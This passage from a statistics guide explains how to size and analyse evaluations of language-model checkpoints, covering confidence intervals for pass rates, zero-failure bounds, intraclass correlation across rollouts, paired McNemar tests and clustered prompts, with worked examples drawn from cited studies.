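Later work largely agrees about single rates. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the usual interval fell short of 95% coverage at every pass rate it examined, most severely for small sets and high rates. The Wilson interval usually came within 2.5 points of 95%, though its coverage dropped to 89% with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. The paper favours the closely related Agresti-Coull interval, whose coverage never fell below 92.5%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) chose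 the Wilson interval for single pass rates after running simulations with 15 to 100 items. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes a framework for large-scale evaluation, also uses Wilson.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, does not solve the problem. It resamples the observed marks many times, with replacement, and uses the spread of the averages to form an interval. When all 20 marks are passes, every resample averages 100%, so the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow on small sets, much like the usual intervals, and Arawjo strongly advises against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 items.

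To compare two independent rates, Bowyer and colleagues suggest drawing a few thousand values from each checkpoint's beta distribution and subtracting the later checkpoint's values from the earlier one's. The middle 95% of the differences forms the interval, and the share above zero is the probability that the rate fell. If 195 of 300 prompts pass at the earlier checkpoint and 180 of 300 different prompts pass at the later one, the measured fall is five points and the probability of a real fall is about 90%, even though the change is not significant in an ordinary test. The 90% figure assumes at the start that the two rates are unrelated and could be anything. A team usually has good reason to expect similar rates from two checkpoints of the same model, which would make a real fall of several points less likely than this calculation suggests.

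The sample-size formula relies on the normal approximation, which Miller defends for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works well with thousands, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large sets, and that nobody can say in advance exactly how many questions are enough. That is a good reason to report Wilson intervals by default, but it hardly affects the running example. With 1,468 prompts and a measured rate of 65%, the usual interval is 62.6% to 67.4% and the Wilson interval is 62.5% to 67.4%.

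The warning matters more when a team splits a large set into small ones. If the team divides 1,468 prompts evenly among ten subjects and tests each subject separately, each subject has about 147 prompts and a minimum detectable fall of about 16 points. Subjects with pass rates near 100% also need one of the better intervals.

When pass rates are expected to be near 0% or 100%, a team can replace the formula with an exact calculation. Stata does this for Fisher's exact test, a method for comparing two small sets of counts, by adding up the probabilities of every pair of results that would produce a signal. Stata cannot calculate the sample size directly for this test, so the user has to try different sizes until the power is high enough. Fisher's test tends to be cautious, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, so the resulting sample size will usually be larger than the one from the formula.

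### When nothing fails

A team may grade a set of outputs and find no failures, or search for a known hack and find none. The measured rate is then zero, but the true rate may not be. If each output independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that would make this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

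The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If there are no failures in 100 outputs, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. If there are none in 300, it could be as high as about 1%. To show with 95% confidence that a hack occurs in fewer than one output in a thousand, a team needs about 3,000 outputs with no hacks. This bound is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided exact 95% interval is higher, at about 3.7/n, because half of the 5% error is allotted to the lower end.

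The bound covers only failures the grader can recognise. It also assumes independent outputs, so 300 rollouts of the same 20 prompts do not justify a bound of 1%.

When a team finds no hacks at one checkpoint and a few at the next, the choice of test can determine whether the difference is statistically significant. With 300 outputs at each checkpoint, the usual test detects a change once the later count reaches four, while Fisher's exact test requires six. If the later count is four or five, the team would do better to read those hacks or grade more outputs than to argue over which test is right.

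A rate near 0% or 100% can change only slightly in that direction, and the change may be too small to detect. In Dalgaard's example, the baseline is 90% with 30 observations per group, but detecting even a rise to 100% with 80% power would need 74 per group. In a Stata example with a 1.5% baseline and 550 people per group, the smallest fall that the test can detect with 80% power is to 0.03%. With 550 outputs per checkpoint, a team monitoring a hack that appears in 1.5% of outputs could not reliably tell whether a fix had halved the rate.

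## Several rollouts per prompt

The formula for the running example requires 1,468 prompts at each checkpoint, with one rollout per prompt. Training systems often take 8 or 16 rollouts of each prompt, but rollouts of the same prompt tend to agree. A team therefore can't take 8 rollouts of just 184 prompts and count the 1,472 results as independent observations. If the model always solves a certain problem, the seven rollouts after the first add no information about how it does on other problems.

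### What extra rollouts add

Suppose that a rollout of prompt i passes with probability pᵢ, and that pᵢ averages p over the population of prompts. Miller splits the variance of a single result into two parts:

between-prompt variance = variance of pᵢ

within-prompt variance = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first part reflects differences in difficulty, and the second reflects chance in the model's attempts. For pass-or-fail marks they add up to p(1 − p), the variance in the earlier formulas. Averaging K rollouts of a prompt divides the within-prompt part by K. It leaves the between-prompt part alone, because all K rollouts share the same pᵢ. Averaging over n prompts then divides both parts by n:

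Var(measured rate) = [between + within/K]/n

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the between-prompt share of the total, or between/(between + within). It equals 0 if every prompt has the same chance of passing, and 1 if each prompt either always passes or always fails. It is also the correlation between two rollouts of the same prompt. Writing the two parts as ρp(1 − p) and (1 − ρ)p(1 − p) turns the variance into

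Var(measured rate) = p(1 − p)/(nK) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance that nK independent rollouts would have. The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies that variance. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* traces the idea to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people in clusters. Dividing nK by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent rollouts that would give the same precision.

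In the running example, suppose that ρ is 0.4 at both checkpoints and K is 8. The design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.4 = 3.8, so the team needs 1,468 × 3.8 ≈ 5,580 rollouts per checkpoint, spread over 698 prompts. That is about half as many prompts as with one rollout each, but nearly four times as many rollouts. Adding more rollouts per prompt would help only a little. Even with an unlimited number, the team would still need 588 prompts because the between-prompt variance would remain.

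In the example from Miller given earlier, pᵢ is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average of pᵢ² is then 1/3, so the between-prompt variance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, the within-prompt variance is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and ρ is 1/3. Compared with one rollout per prompt, K rollouts multiply the variance by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two rollouts remove a third of the variance, four remove half and six remove five ninths, and the reduction approaches two thirds as K grows.

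### The error of pooling

Pooling all the rollouts and dividing p(1 − p) by nK assumes that ρ is zero. If ρ is 0.4 for the 184 prompts with 8 rollouts each, the effective sample size is 387, not 1,472. The standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is then about 3.5 points, but the pooled formula gives 1.8. Using the pooled figure would produce false alarms about 31% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The correct standard error brings the false-alarm rate back to 5%, but the test has only about 30% power to detect the fall from 65% to 60%.

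The error grows with the number of rollouts. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran AI agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. On 86 questions of medium difficulty, GPT-5 with web search had a pass rate of 54.2%. Their paper gives the pooled formula as its standard error, which would produce a 95% interval of 52.9% to 55.5%. The interval they report is 44.9% to 63.5%, about seven times as wide and close to what the correct formula gives. They measured a ρ of 0.745 on these questions, so the 5,504 rollouts were worth about 115 independent ones.

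The remedy is to average each prompt's rollouts first, then divide the standard deviation of the n averages by √n. This gives the right standard error without an estimate of ρ, because the variation in the averages already includes both differences between prompts and randomness between rollouts. The team needs ρ only for planning.

Averaging each prompt's rollouts first also prevents a bias when some prompts get more rollouts than others. Suppose half the prompts pass 90% of the time and get 4 rollouts each, while the other half pass 40% of the time and get 16. The average over prompts is 65%, but the pooled rate is 50%, because four fifths of the rollouts come from the harder prompts.

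### Estimating ρ from a log

A team can estimate ρ from any log that records how many of each prompt's rollouts passed. This invented log covers 100 prompts with 8 rollouts each:

| Rollouts that passed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 29 |

1. Calculate each prompt's pass rate, r. The average here is 65%.
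2. Average r(1 − r) over the prompts and multiply by K/(K − 1). This gives a within-prompt variance of 0.1203 × 8/7 = 0.1375.
3. Calculate the variance of r across prompts, which is 0.1083, and subtract the within-prompt variance divided by K. This gives a between-prompt variance of 0.1083 − 0.0172 = 0.0911.
4. Divide the between-prompt variance by the sum of the two. The result is 0.0911/0.2286, or about 0.40.

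Both corrections matter because r comes from only a few rollouts. A prompt that passes all 8 times could still fail on another try. *Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the probability that all K results agree as pᵢᴷ + (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ, which is about 43% for 8 rollouts of a prompt that passes 90% of the time. When all the results agree, the measured within-prompt variance is zero, and multiplying by K/(K − 1) corrects for this underestimate on average. The subtraction in the third step removes the variance that chance adds to the measured rates, which would differ even between equally hard prompts.

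Mustahsan and colleagues left out the subtraction, and their estimates of ρ fell as they added runs. For GPT-4o with web search on the easiest GAIA questions, the estimate was 0.648 with two runs per question and 0.561 with 64. They concluded that a stable estimate takes 8 to 16 runs per question on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest. But with two runs, half the within-prompt variance remains in the variance of the averages, which by itself would raise an estimate of 0.561 to about 0.64. With the subtraction, even two runs give a noisy but roughly unbiased estimate. Wang tested the same correction on a harder problem, estimating the between-prompt variance of the difference between two models from five runs per question. Without the correction, the typical error was about 70% even with 2,000 questions.

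The number of prompts also limits how precisely a team can estimate ρ. For the log above, the standard error of ρ is about 0.05, so values from 0.31 to 0.49 are plausible. With 8 rollouts per prompt, the running example would need about 580 prompts if ρ is 0.31 and about 810 if it is 0.49, so a cautious team would plan for 810.

The log must also include every prompt, even those whose rollouts all pass or all fail. Such prompts contribute nothing to the training update described earlier, so a team may discard them before saving its results. Removing the 35 such prompts from the log above would lower the estimate of ρ from 0.40 to 0.15, and the team would plan for about 375 prompts instead of the 698 it needs.

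### Measured correlations

Published estimates of ρ range from below 0.1 to almost 0.8. The lowest, 0.077, comes from *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studied errors in information an agent stores for itself, using ten runs on each of 36 facts. Even this small correlation produced a design effect of 1.69, which raised the number of runs needed per group from 97 to 164.

*Who Gets Named* (2026) examined whether language models name individual people in their answers. Each of 120 prompts received 20 answers, five from each of four models. ρ was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of 407. This ρ also reflects differences between the models' answers to the same prompt, so it isn't quite the ρ of a single model.

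The tool-use experiment in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) has a ρ of about 0.2. Its design has 864 runs per condition but an effective sample size of only 400 to 550. The paper estimates that its five-point margins would require about 1,500, close to the 1,468 in the running example.

Correlations tend to be higher on tests of whether an answer is correct. Besides GAIA, Mustahsan and colleagues used 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires agents to find and combine facts from several documents. Wang's online results for 150 models imply a ρ of about two thirds on each of two sets of software-repair tasks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

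The table shows what each value would mean for the running example with 8 rollouts per prompt.

| Measurement | ρ | Design effect | Prompts per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, stored facts | 0.08 | 1.5 | 283 |
| *Attributing Agent Failures*, tool use | 0.2 | 2.4 | 441 |
| *Who Gets Named*, naming people | 0.26 | 2.8 | 515 |
| Running example | 0.4 | 3.8 | 698 |
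| Mustahsan and colleagues, GAIA | 0.30 to 0.77 | 3.1 to 6.4 | 574 to 1,178 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, FRAMES | 0.50 to 0.74 | 4.5 to 6.1 | 821 to 1,128 |
| Wang, software repair | about 0.67 | 5.7 | about 1,040 |

A ρ of 0.4 may be optimistic for a team that grades correctness. On FRAMES, four agents had pass rates between 62% and 68%, close to the 65% baseline, and their ρ ranged from 0.66 to 0.74. At a ρ of 0.7, taking 8 rollouts per prompt instead of one would reduce the number of prompts only from 1,468 to 1,083. These ρ values come from small question sets and agents that use search tools, so they are a starting point until a team has its own log.

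Some tasks are much less predictable. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, scores on all nine metrics varied more between repeated trials of the same scenario than between scenarios, which implies a ρ below one half.

A grader that gives inconsistent marks also lowers ρ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judge models score the same answers to 29 questions 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in scores came from the judges' inconsistency. If a team grades each rollout once, this noise becomes part of the within-prompt variance. Grading one rollout 8 times can't replace grading 8 rollouts, because it averages out some of the grader's noise but none of the variation between the model's rollouts.

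### Why ρ changes during training

Training changes the chance of passing on each prompt, and ρ changes with it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 mathematics problems, with 8 rollouts per problem. Over 20 passes through the set, the share of problems with at least 7 correct rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Problems that the model nearly always solves have little within-prompt variance. If other problems remain unsolved, most of the variance lies between prompts and ρ is high.

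*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) interprets earlier results similarly, suggesting that reinforcement learning pushes some problems toward certain success and makes others less likely to be solved. Wang also found that better models have more questions whose chance of passing is near 0 or 1. Wang describes these chances with a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, which makes ρ one half whatever the pass rate. However, Wang fitted this distribution to the combined answers of several models with similar accuracy. Combining models smooths out some of the differences between questions, so ρ may be higher for a single model.

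But ρ can also fall as a model improves. If every prompt reached a 95% chance of passing, the prompts would no longer differ and ρ would be zero. On FRAMES, GPT-5 with web search had a higher pass rate than GPT-4o with web search (77% against 64%) but a lower ρ (0.50 against 0.74). On all three levels of GAIA, GPT-5 had the higher pass rate and the higher ρ.

If a team plans for a ρ of 0.4 but ρ rises to 0.6 at both checkpoints, the power to detect the fall from 65% to 60% with 698 prompts and 8 rollouts each drops from 80% to about 67%. If ρ differs between the checkpoints, the team should multiply each checkpoint's p(1 − p) by its own design effect before adding the two products.

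It is therefore worth re-estimating ρ periodically on held-out prompts. Training prompts can give a different estimate because the model has been trained on them.

The sampling temperature should also match the one used for monitoring. When Wang compared pairs of models on a code-reasoning test, differences between questions caused most of the noise at a temperature of 0.2, and randomness in the answers caused most of it at 0.8. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures. Lowering the temperature to get more consistent rollouts may therefore just move variance from within prompts to between prompts, where extra rollouts can't reduce it.

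### Choosing the number of rollouts

If new prompts cost nothing, the best way to use a fixed number of rollouts is to run one per prompt. With the total nK fixed, increasing n shrinks the between-prompt part of the variance and leaves the within-prompt part, within/(nK), unchanged. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 rollouts and a between-prompt variance five times the within-prompt variance. Taking 4 rollouts of each of 100 questions gives a standard error 68% lower than taking 40 rollouts of each of 10 questions.

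New prompts do cost something, though. Someone may have to write the prompt, check the reference answer and make sure the prompt stays out of the training data. Let a new prompt cost a and a rollout, including grading, cost b. The cost of a checkpoint is n(a + Kb), and reaching a chosen variance V takes n = [between + within/K]/V prompts. The cost is therefore

(a + Kb) × (between + within/K)/V

When multiplied out, this has one term that grows with K, Kb × between, and one that shrinks, a × within/K. The cost is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

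K = √[(a/b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

The best number of rollouts per prompt falls as ρ rises and increases as prompts become more expensive. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule for dividing a budget between cheap automatic scores and expensive reference labels.

If a prompt costs as much as 10 rollouts and ρ is 0.4, the best K is √(10 × 1.5) = 3.9, or about 4. The table applies these costs to the running example.

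| Rollouts per prompt | Prompts per checkpoint | Rollouts per checkpoint | Total cost, in rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,468 | 1,468 | 16,148 |
| 2 | 1,028 | 2,056 | 12,336 |
| 4 | 808 | 3,232 | 11,312 |
| 8 | 698 | 5,584 | 12,564 |
| 16 | 643 | 10,288 | 16,718 |

Any K from 2 to 8 costs at most about 11% more than the best choice, so a rough estimate of the costs is good enough. Eight rollouts per prompt would be the best choice only if a prompt cost about 43 times as much as a rollout. The number of rollouts per prompt used in training is a poor guide to K, because the training algorithm needs several to compare with one another. Khatri and colleagues' held-out set had 1,000 prompts with 16 rollouts each. If ρ were 0.4, about 1,260 prompts with 4 rollouts each would give the same precision with less than a third as many rollouts in total.

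Sometimes a team can't get more prompts and can only add rollouts. With a different set of 500 prompts at each checkpoint and a ρ of 0.4, the minimum detectable fall from 65% is 8.6 points with one rollout per prompt, 5.9 with 8 and 5.4 with an unlimited number. No number of rollouts would give the team 80% power to detect a five-point fall.

This limit disappears if the team cares only about the pass rate on a fixed set of prompts, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. Between-prompt variance then drops out, so every extra rollout helps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. Repeated runs of the same system gave pass rates that differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with standard deviations above 1.5 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises their power analysis, in which detecting a two-point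 improvement takes about 9 runs and a one-point improvement about 36. The formula for two independent averages gives the same numbers for a standard deviation of 1.5 points. For a two-point improvement, 7.85 × 2 × 1.5²/2² is about 9.

With a fixed set, a team can also save rollouts by giving more of them to unpredictable prompts. This method, Neyman allocation, makes each prompt's number of rollouts proportional to √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), so a prompt that nearly always passes gets few. The team has to estimate pᵢ as it goes. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) tested a version of this on 107 combinations of benchmark and checkpoint, with average budgets of 8 to 64 rollouts per task. That version reduced variance by 12.8% to 33.6% on average, compared with giving every task the same number of rollouts.

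The gain would be much smaller for a team estimating the pass rate over the whole population of prompts. With a ρ of 0.4 and 8 rollouts per prompt, about 16% of the variance of the measured rate comes from within prompts. Cutting that part by a third would reduce the total variance by only about 5%.

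## Measuring the same prompts twice

In the designs so far, the team used different prompts at each checkpoint, so part of any measured difference could come from one set being easier. Running both checkpoints on the same prompts removes much of this noise. A prompt that is hard for one checkpoint tends to be hard for the other, so its difficulty largely cancels when the team subtracts one result from the other.

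### The variance of a paired difference

With one rollout per checkpoint, each prompt has a difference of 1 if it went from pass to fail, −1 if it went from fail to pass, and 0 if its mark stayed the same. The average of these differences is the measured fall. Its variance depends on the paired correlation, r, which is the correlation between the two marks on the same prompt. For a single prompt, the difference D has variance

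Var(D) = p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2) − 2r√(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

The standard error of the measured fall is √(Var(D)/n), and the sample-size formula becomes

n = (z for significance + z for power)² × Var(D) / (p1 − p2)²

When r = 0, this formula is the same as the one for separate prompts. In the running example, an r of 0.3 lowers the variance from 0.4675 to 0.3273 and the number of prompts needed per checkpoint from 1,468 to 1,028. Both checkpoints use the same prompts, so the team needs 2,056 rollouts instead of 2,936 and about a third as many prompts in total.

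| Paired correlation, r | Prompts, each run at both checkpoints | Share of prompts whose mark changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,468 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 1,028 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 735 | 24% |
| 0.7 | 441 | 14% |

When the two pass rates are close, pairing multiplies the number of prompts needed per checkpoint by about 1 − r. *Some Practical Considerations and a Crude Formula for Estimating Sample Size* gives an easily remembered version, n = 16p(1 − p)(1 − r)/d², where d is the change to detect. With p set to the average rate of 62.5%, the formula gives 1,050 prompts per checkpoint.

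The team has to analyse the results as pairs too. If it ran 1,028 shared prompts but used the standard error for separate sets, the test's power would drop from 80% to about 68%.

### Counting the prompts that changed

Prompts that pass both times or fail both times add nothing to the measured difference. The McNemar test therefore uses only the prompts whose mark changed. If b prompts went from pass to fail and c went from fail to pass, the test statistic is

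z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

If the pass rate is the same at both checkpoints, a prompt whose result changed is equally likely to have gone from pass to fail or from fail to pass, and the absolute value of z exceeds 1.96 about 5% of the time. SAS shows how to convert two pass rates and a correlation into the expected share of prompts that change in each direction. In the running example, 19% of prompts go from pass to fail and 14% go from fail to pass. With 1,028 prompts, those shares are about 195 and 144 prompts, and z is about 2.8.

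The test has its own sample-size formula, which SAS attributes to Connor. With s for the share of prompts whose mark changes and d for the fall in the pass rate, it is

n = [z for significance × √s + z for power × √(s − d²)]² / d²

This gives 1,034 prompts, slightly more than 1,028, because the first term uses the variance that would apply if the pass rate had not changed. Miettinen's alternative, which SAS describes as usually a little more accurate, gives 1,030.

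If ρ is 0.4, as in the previous section, running the same checkpoint twice would change about 27% of the marks. So when a third of the marks differ between two checkpoints, most of the changes are due to chance. Running the same checkpoint twice is also a useful check on the whole procedure, because the team knows the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model.

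### How much pairing saves in practice

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of pairing on data from a public leaderboard. The data covered five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests, giving ten pairs of models per test and 40 comparisons in all. Pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. These factors compare pairing with the standard calculation for separate sets of questions. Kotawala calls that calculation Miller's unpaired formula, but Miller's sample-size formula is itself paired.

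A median saving of 2.15 implies an r of about 0.53, so the 0.3 in the running example is cautious. Closely related models can have a much higher r. On MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 multiple-choice questions, two versions of a model called calme had an r of 0.92 and differed by 1.2 points. Detecting that difference takes about 1,700 questions if both models answer the same ones, compared with about 22,500 per model if they answer different ones. Two neighbouring models from different families, Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz, had an r of only 0.45.

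Successive checkpoints of one model are also closely related, but random sampling of answers lowers r because the rollouts at two checkpoints share only the prompt. If ρ is the same at both checkpoints, r equals ρ multiplied by the correlation between the prompts' underlying chances of passing, so r can't exceed ρ. A team with a ρ of 0.4 should not plan for an r of 0.9, however similar its checkpoints are. It should also allow for error in its estimate of r, because the running example would need 1,175 prompts if r were 0.2 and 881 if it were 0.4.

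Kotawala classed 11 of the 40 comparisons as unresolved even with pairing, meaning the test had too few questions to detect a gap of the measured size with 80% power. All seven gaps of two points or less were unresolved, as were four of the ten between two and five points, but no larger gaps were. In one close case, two models answered the same 10,042 questions. Only the first model was right on 295 of them and only the second on 249, so the difference was barely significant (z = 1.97). Detecting a true gap of that size, 0.46 points, with 80% power would take about 20,000 questions.

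For a single comparison, "unresolved" means only that the measured gap is less than 2.80 standard errors, not that the two models are equally good. The label has the weaknesses of any power calculation based on a measured change, but Kotawala also checked the formula more directly by repeatedly drawing samples of the recommended size from three of the comparisons. The McNemar test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples.

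### A mistaken warning about calculators

Someone whose calculator handles only separate groups might multiply its answer by 1 − r. Kotawala warns that doing this with G\*Power, a widely used power calculator, or with R's pwr package gives half the correct number. According to Kotawala, both return 736 per group for 65% against 60%, and multiplying by 0.7 gives 515.

The documentation for pwr contradicts this. It defines n in *pwr.2p.test* as the number of observations per sample, and its worked example, a one-sided test with an h of 0.3 and 80 observations per sample, has a power of 59.97%. That matches the formula for Cohen's h given earlier. Without that formula's factor of 2, the power would be about 85%. For the running example, the documented formula gives about 1,471 per group, and multiplying by 0.7 gives 1,030, almost exactly the right answer.

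The claim about G\*Power looks wrong for the same reason. UCLA's *two independent proportions power analysis* uses the program to plan a study with two separate groups, and the standard two-group calculation again gives about 1,470 per group. The G\*Power manual (2020) also lists a separate McNemar procedure, so its users don't need the shortcut.

The figure of 736 matches the one-sample formula discussed earlier. A team that started from a one-sample tool would have about half the prompts it needs. The safest check is to confirm that the calculator gives about 1,470 per group for 65% against 60% before adjusting for pairing.

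### Several rollouts on shared prompts

Extra rollouts are more valuable with pairing, which removes much of the between-prompt variance that they can't reduce. Miller's formula for K rollouts per prompt at each checkpoint is

n = (z for significance + z for power)² × [ω² + (σ1² + σ2²)/K] / (p1 − p2)²

Here σ1² and σ2² are the within-prompt variances at the two checkpoints, and ω² is the variance across prompts in how much the chance of passing changed. If every prompt's chance of passing fell by exactly five percentage points, ω² would be zero. With r = 0.3 and ρ = 0.4, ω² is 0.047 and the two within-prompt variances add up to 0.281.

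The table compares separate and shared prompts for the running example, again assuming that a new prompt costs as much as 10 rollouts. The costs cover both checkpoints.

| Rollouts per prompt at each checkpoint | Separate prompts per checkpoint | Shared prompts | Cost with separate prompts, in rollouts | Cost with shared prompts, in rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,468 | 1,028 | 32,296 | 12,336 |
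| 2 | 1,028 | 588 | 24,672 | 8,232 |
| 4 | 808 | 368 | 22,624 | 6,624 |
| 8 | 698 | 258 | 25,128 | 6,708 |
| 16 | 643 | 202 | 33,436 | 8,484 |

Using the same prompts for both checkpoints cuts the number of prompts needed per checkpoint by a factor of 2.7 with 8 rollouts per prompt, and by a factor of 1.4 with a single rollout. The cheapest paired design uses 5 or 6 rollouts per prompt and costs less than a third as much as the cheapest design with separate prompts.

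The McNemar test works only with one mark per prompt at each checkpoint. With several rollouts, the team should average each prompt's marks at each checkpoint, subtract one average from the other, and divide the standard deviation of these differences by √n to get the standard error. The single-rollout formula needs the correlation between single rollouts, which is 0.3 in this example. The correlation between averages of 8 rollouts is 0.63, and using it in that formula would give about 540 prompts instead of 1,028.

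Wang compared prediction noise, which comes from sampling answers, with data noise, which comes from choosing questions, across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these approximate figures for two models that each solve about half:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
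| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Averaging removes the prediction noise, and pairing removes the part of the data noise that the two models share. Either method alone lowers the threshold by about a quarter, but together they lower it by roughly two thirds or more.

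In most of Wang's comparisons, prediction noise was larger than the data noise left after pairing. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. The running example has a similar ratio, about 0.41. Wang also found that the variance of a paired difference with one answer per question is often close to p(1 − p), half the variance with separate questions. That corresponds to an r of about 0.5, close to Kotawala's median.

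All of Wang's data come from tests of whether an answer is correct. A grader that marks style or helpfulness could produce a different balance between the two parts. Wang also found exceptions among correctness tests, such as multiple-choice tests on which models score close to chance. A team with at least two rollouts per prompt at each checkpoint can measure both parts from its own logs.

### The limits of a small set

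Even with paired measurements, a very small set can detect only large differences. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) tested several methods for deciding when a model should replace its first answer, using 60 mathematics problems. The exact McNemar test treats each prompt whose result changes as a coin toss. If five results change, all in the same direction, the two-sided probability is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, which is not significant at the 5% level. With six it is 3.1%, so the smallest measured difference that can be significant is 6 out of 60, or 10 percentage points.

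A true effect below 10 points can occasionally produce a significant result by luck. Sethi calculated that the test would detect a true five-point improvement 7.9% of the time, and that reaching 80% power would take 157 problems.

These figures assume that no problem changes in the other direction. In the running example, about 20 of 60 prompts would change result, and the exact test would detect a fall only if at least 15 of those went from pass to fail and no more than 5 went the other way. That is a measured fall of at least 17 points, so the power to detect the real five-point fall would be only about 7%.

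In Sethi's diagnostic test, the model's first answers were wrong on only four of the 60 problems, so a method that replaced only wrong answers could improve at most four results. Because the exact test required six, Sethi concluded that even a perfect method could not have produced a significant result. That conclusion depends on the choice of test, since four changes in one direction give a z of 2.0 in the ordinary McNemar test, just past the threshold for significance.

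Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test's false-alarm rate averaged 2%, so it had less power than the 5% level allows. The ordinary test's rate sometimes exceeded 5%, but by at most 0.4 percentage points. They recommend the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%, and it needed only slightly more pairs than the ordinary test. With the mid-p test, five changes in one direction and none in the other are enough for significance, so the smallest significant difference on 60 prompts is 8.3 percentage points.

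The choice of test hardly matters for a set as large as the running example's, where the exact test would need roughly 40 more prompts than the 1,028. On a small set it can change the result, so the team should choose the test before seeing the data.

### What a fixed set can miss

The easiest way to pair checkpoints is to run every checkpoint on one fixed set of prompts, but the measured changes can then look more precise than they are. With 258 shared prompts and 8 rollouts each, the standard error of the change is 1.2 points for those particular prompts and 1.8 points for the population of prompts. The population figure is larger because another set might contain more of the prompts that got harder. A team that used the smaller figure to draw conclusions about the population would get false alarms about 20% of the time instead of 5%. If the set is a random sample of the population, the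 paired standard error described above avoids this problem because it accounts for how much the change varies from prompt to prompt.

If a fifth of the population is programming prompts and the pass rate on them falls by 25 points while nothing else changes, the overall rate falls by five points. In a random set of 258 prompts, the share of programming prompts could easily be anywhere from 15% to 25%, so the fall on that set could be from 3.8 to 6.2 points. Extra rollouts would measure that fall more precisely but would not bring it closer to five. If the set was not random and contained no programming prompts, the team would see no fall at this check or any later one.

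A set just large enough to detect a change also gives an imprecise estimate of the pass rate itself. In the same design, the 95% interval for the rate at one checkpoint extends about four points to either side, because differences in prompt difficulty don't cancel out as they do when comparing checkpoints. A team that needs both measurements can keep a shared set for comparing checkpoints and occasionally grade a fresh random sample to estimate the rate. The fresh sample can also include kinds of prompts the shared set lacks.

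## Related prompts and reused held-out sets

The sample sizes so far apply when each prompt in a held-out set is an independent draw from the population. Many sets fail this condition from the start because they contain variants of one template, tasks from one code repository, questions about one passage, or translations of one question. A model that fails one prompt in such a group will probably fail others, so the group provides less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. A set can also lose its independence later if the team trains on similar prompts or uses the held-out scores to choose a checkpoint.

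### Prompts from the same source

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much precision a team loses when its problems come from only a few sources. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school mathematics problems with many variants per template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems with a fixed mix of difficulty levels and scored a small mathematics model on them, with 16 attempts per problem.

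| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of the pass rate | How often the usual 95% interval contained the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The usual interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, because its formula ignores where the problems came from.

Templates accounted for a share ρ of about 0.74 of the variance in pass rates between problems. The design effect used earlier for rollouts also applies to sources, with m as the number of problems per source. With ten variants per template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. This ρ is for averages over 16 attempts and would be lower for single marks, which are noisier.

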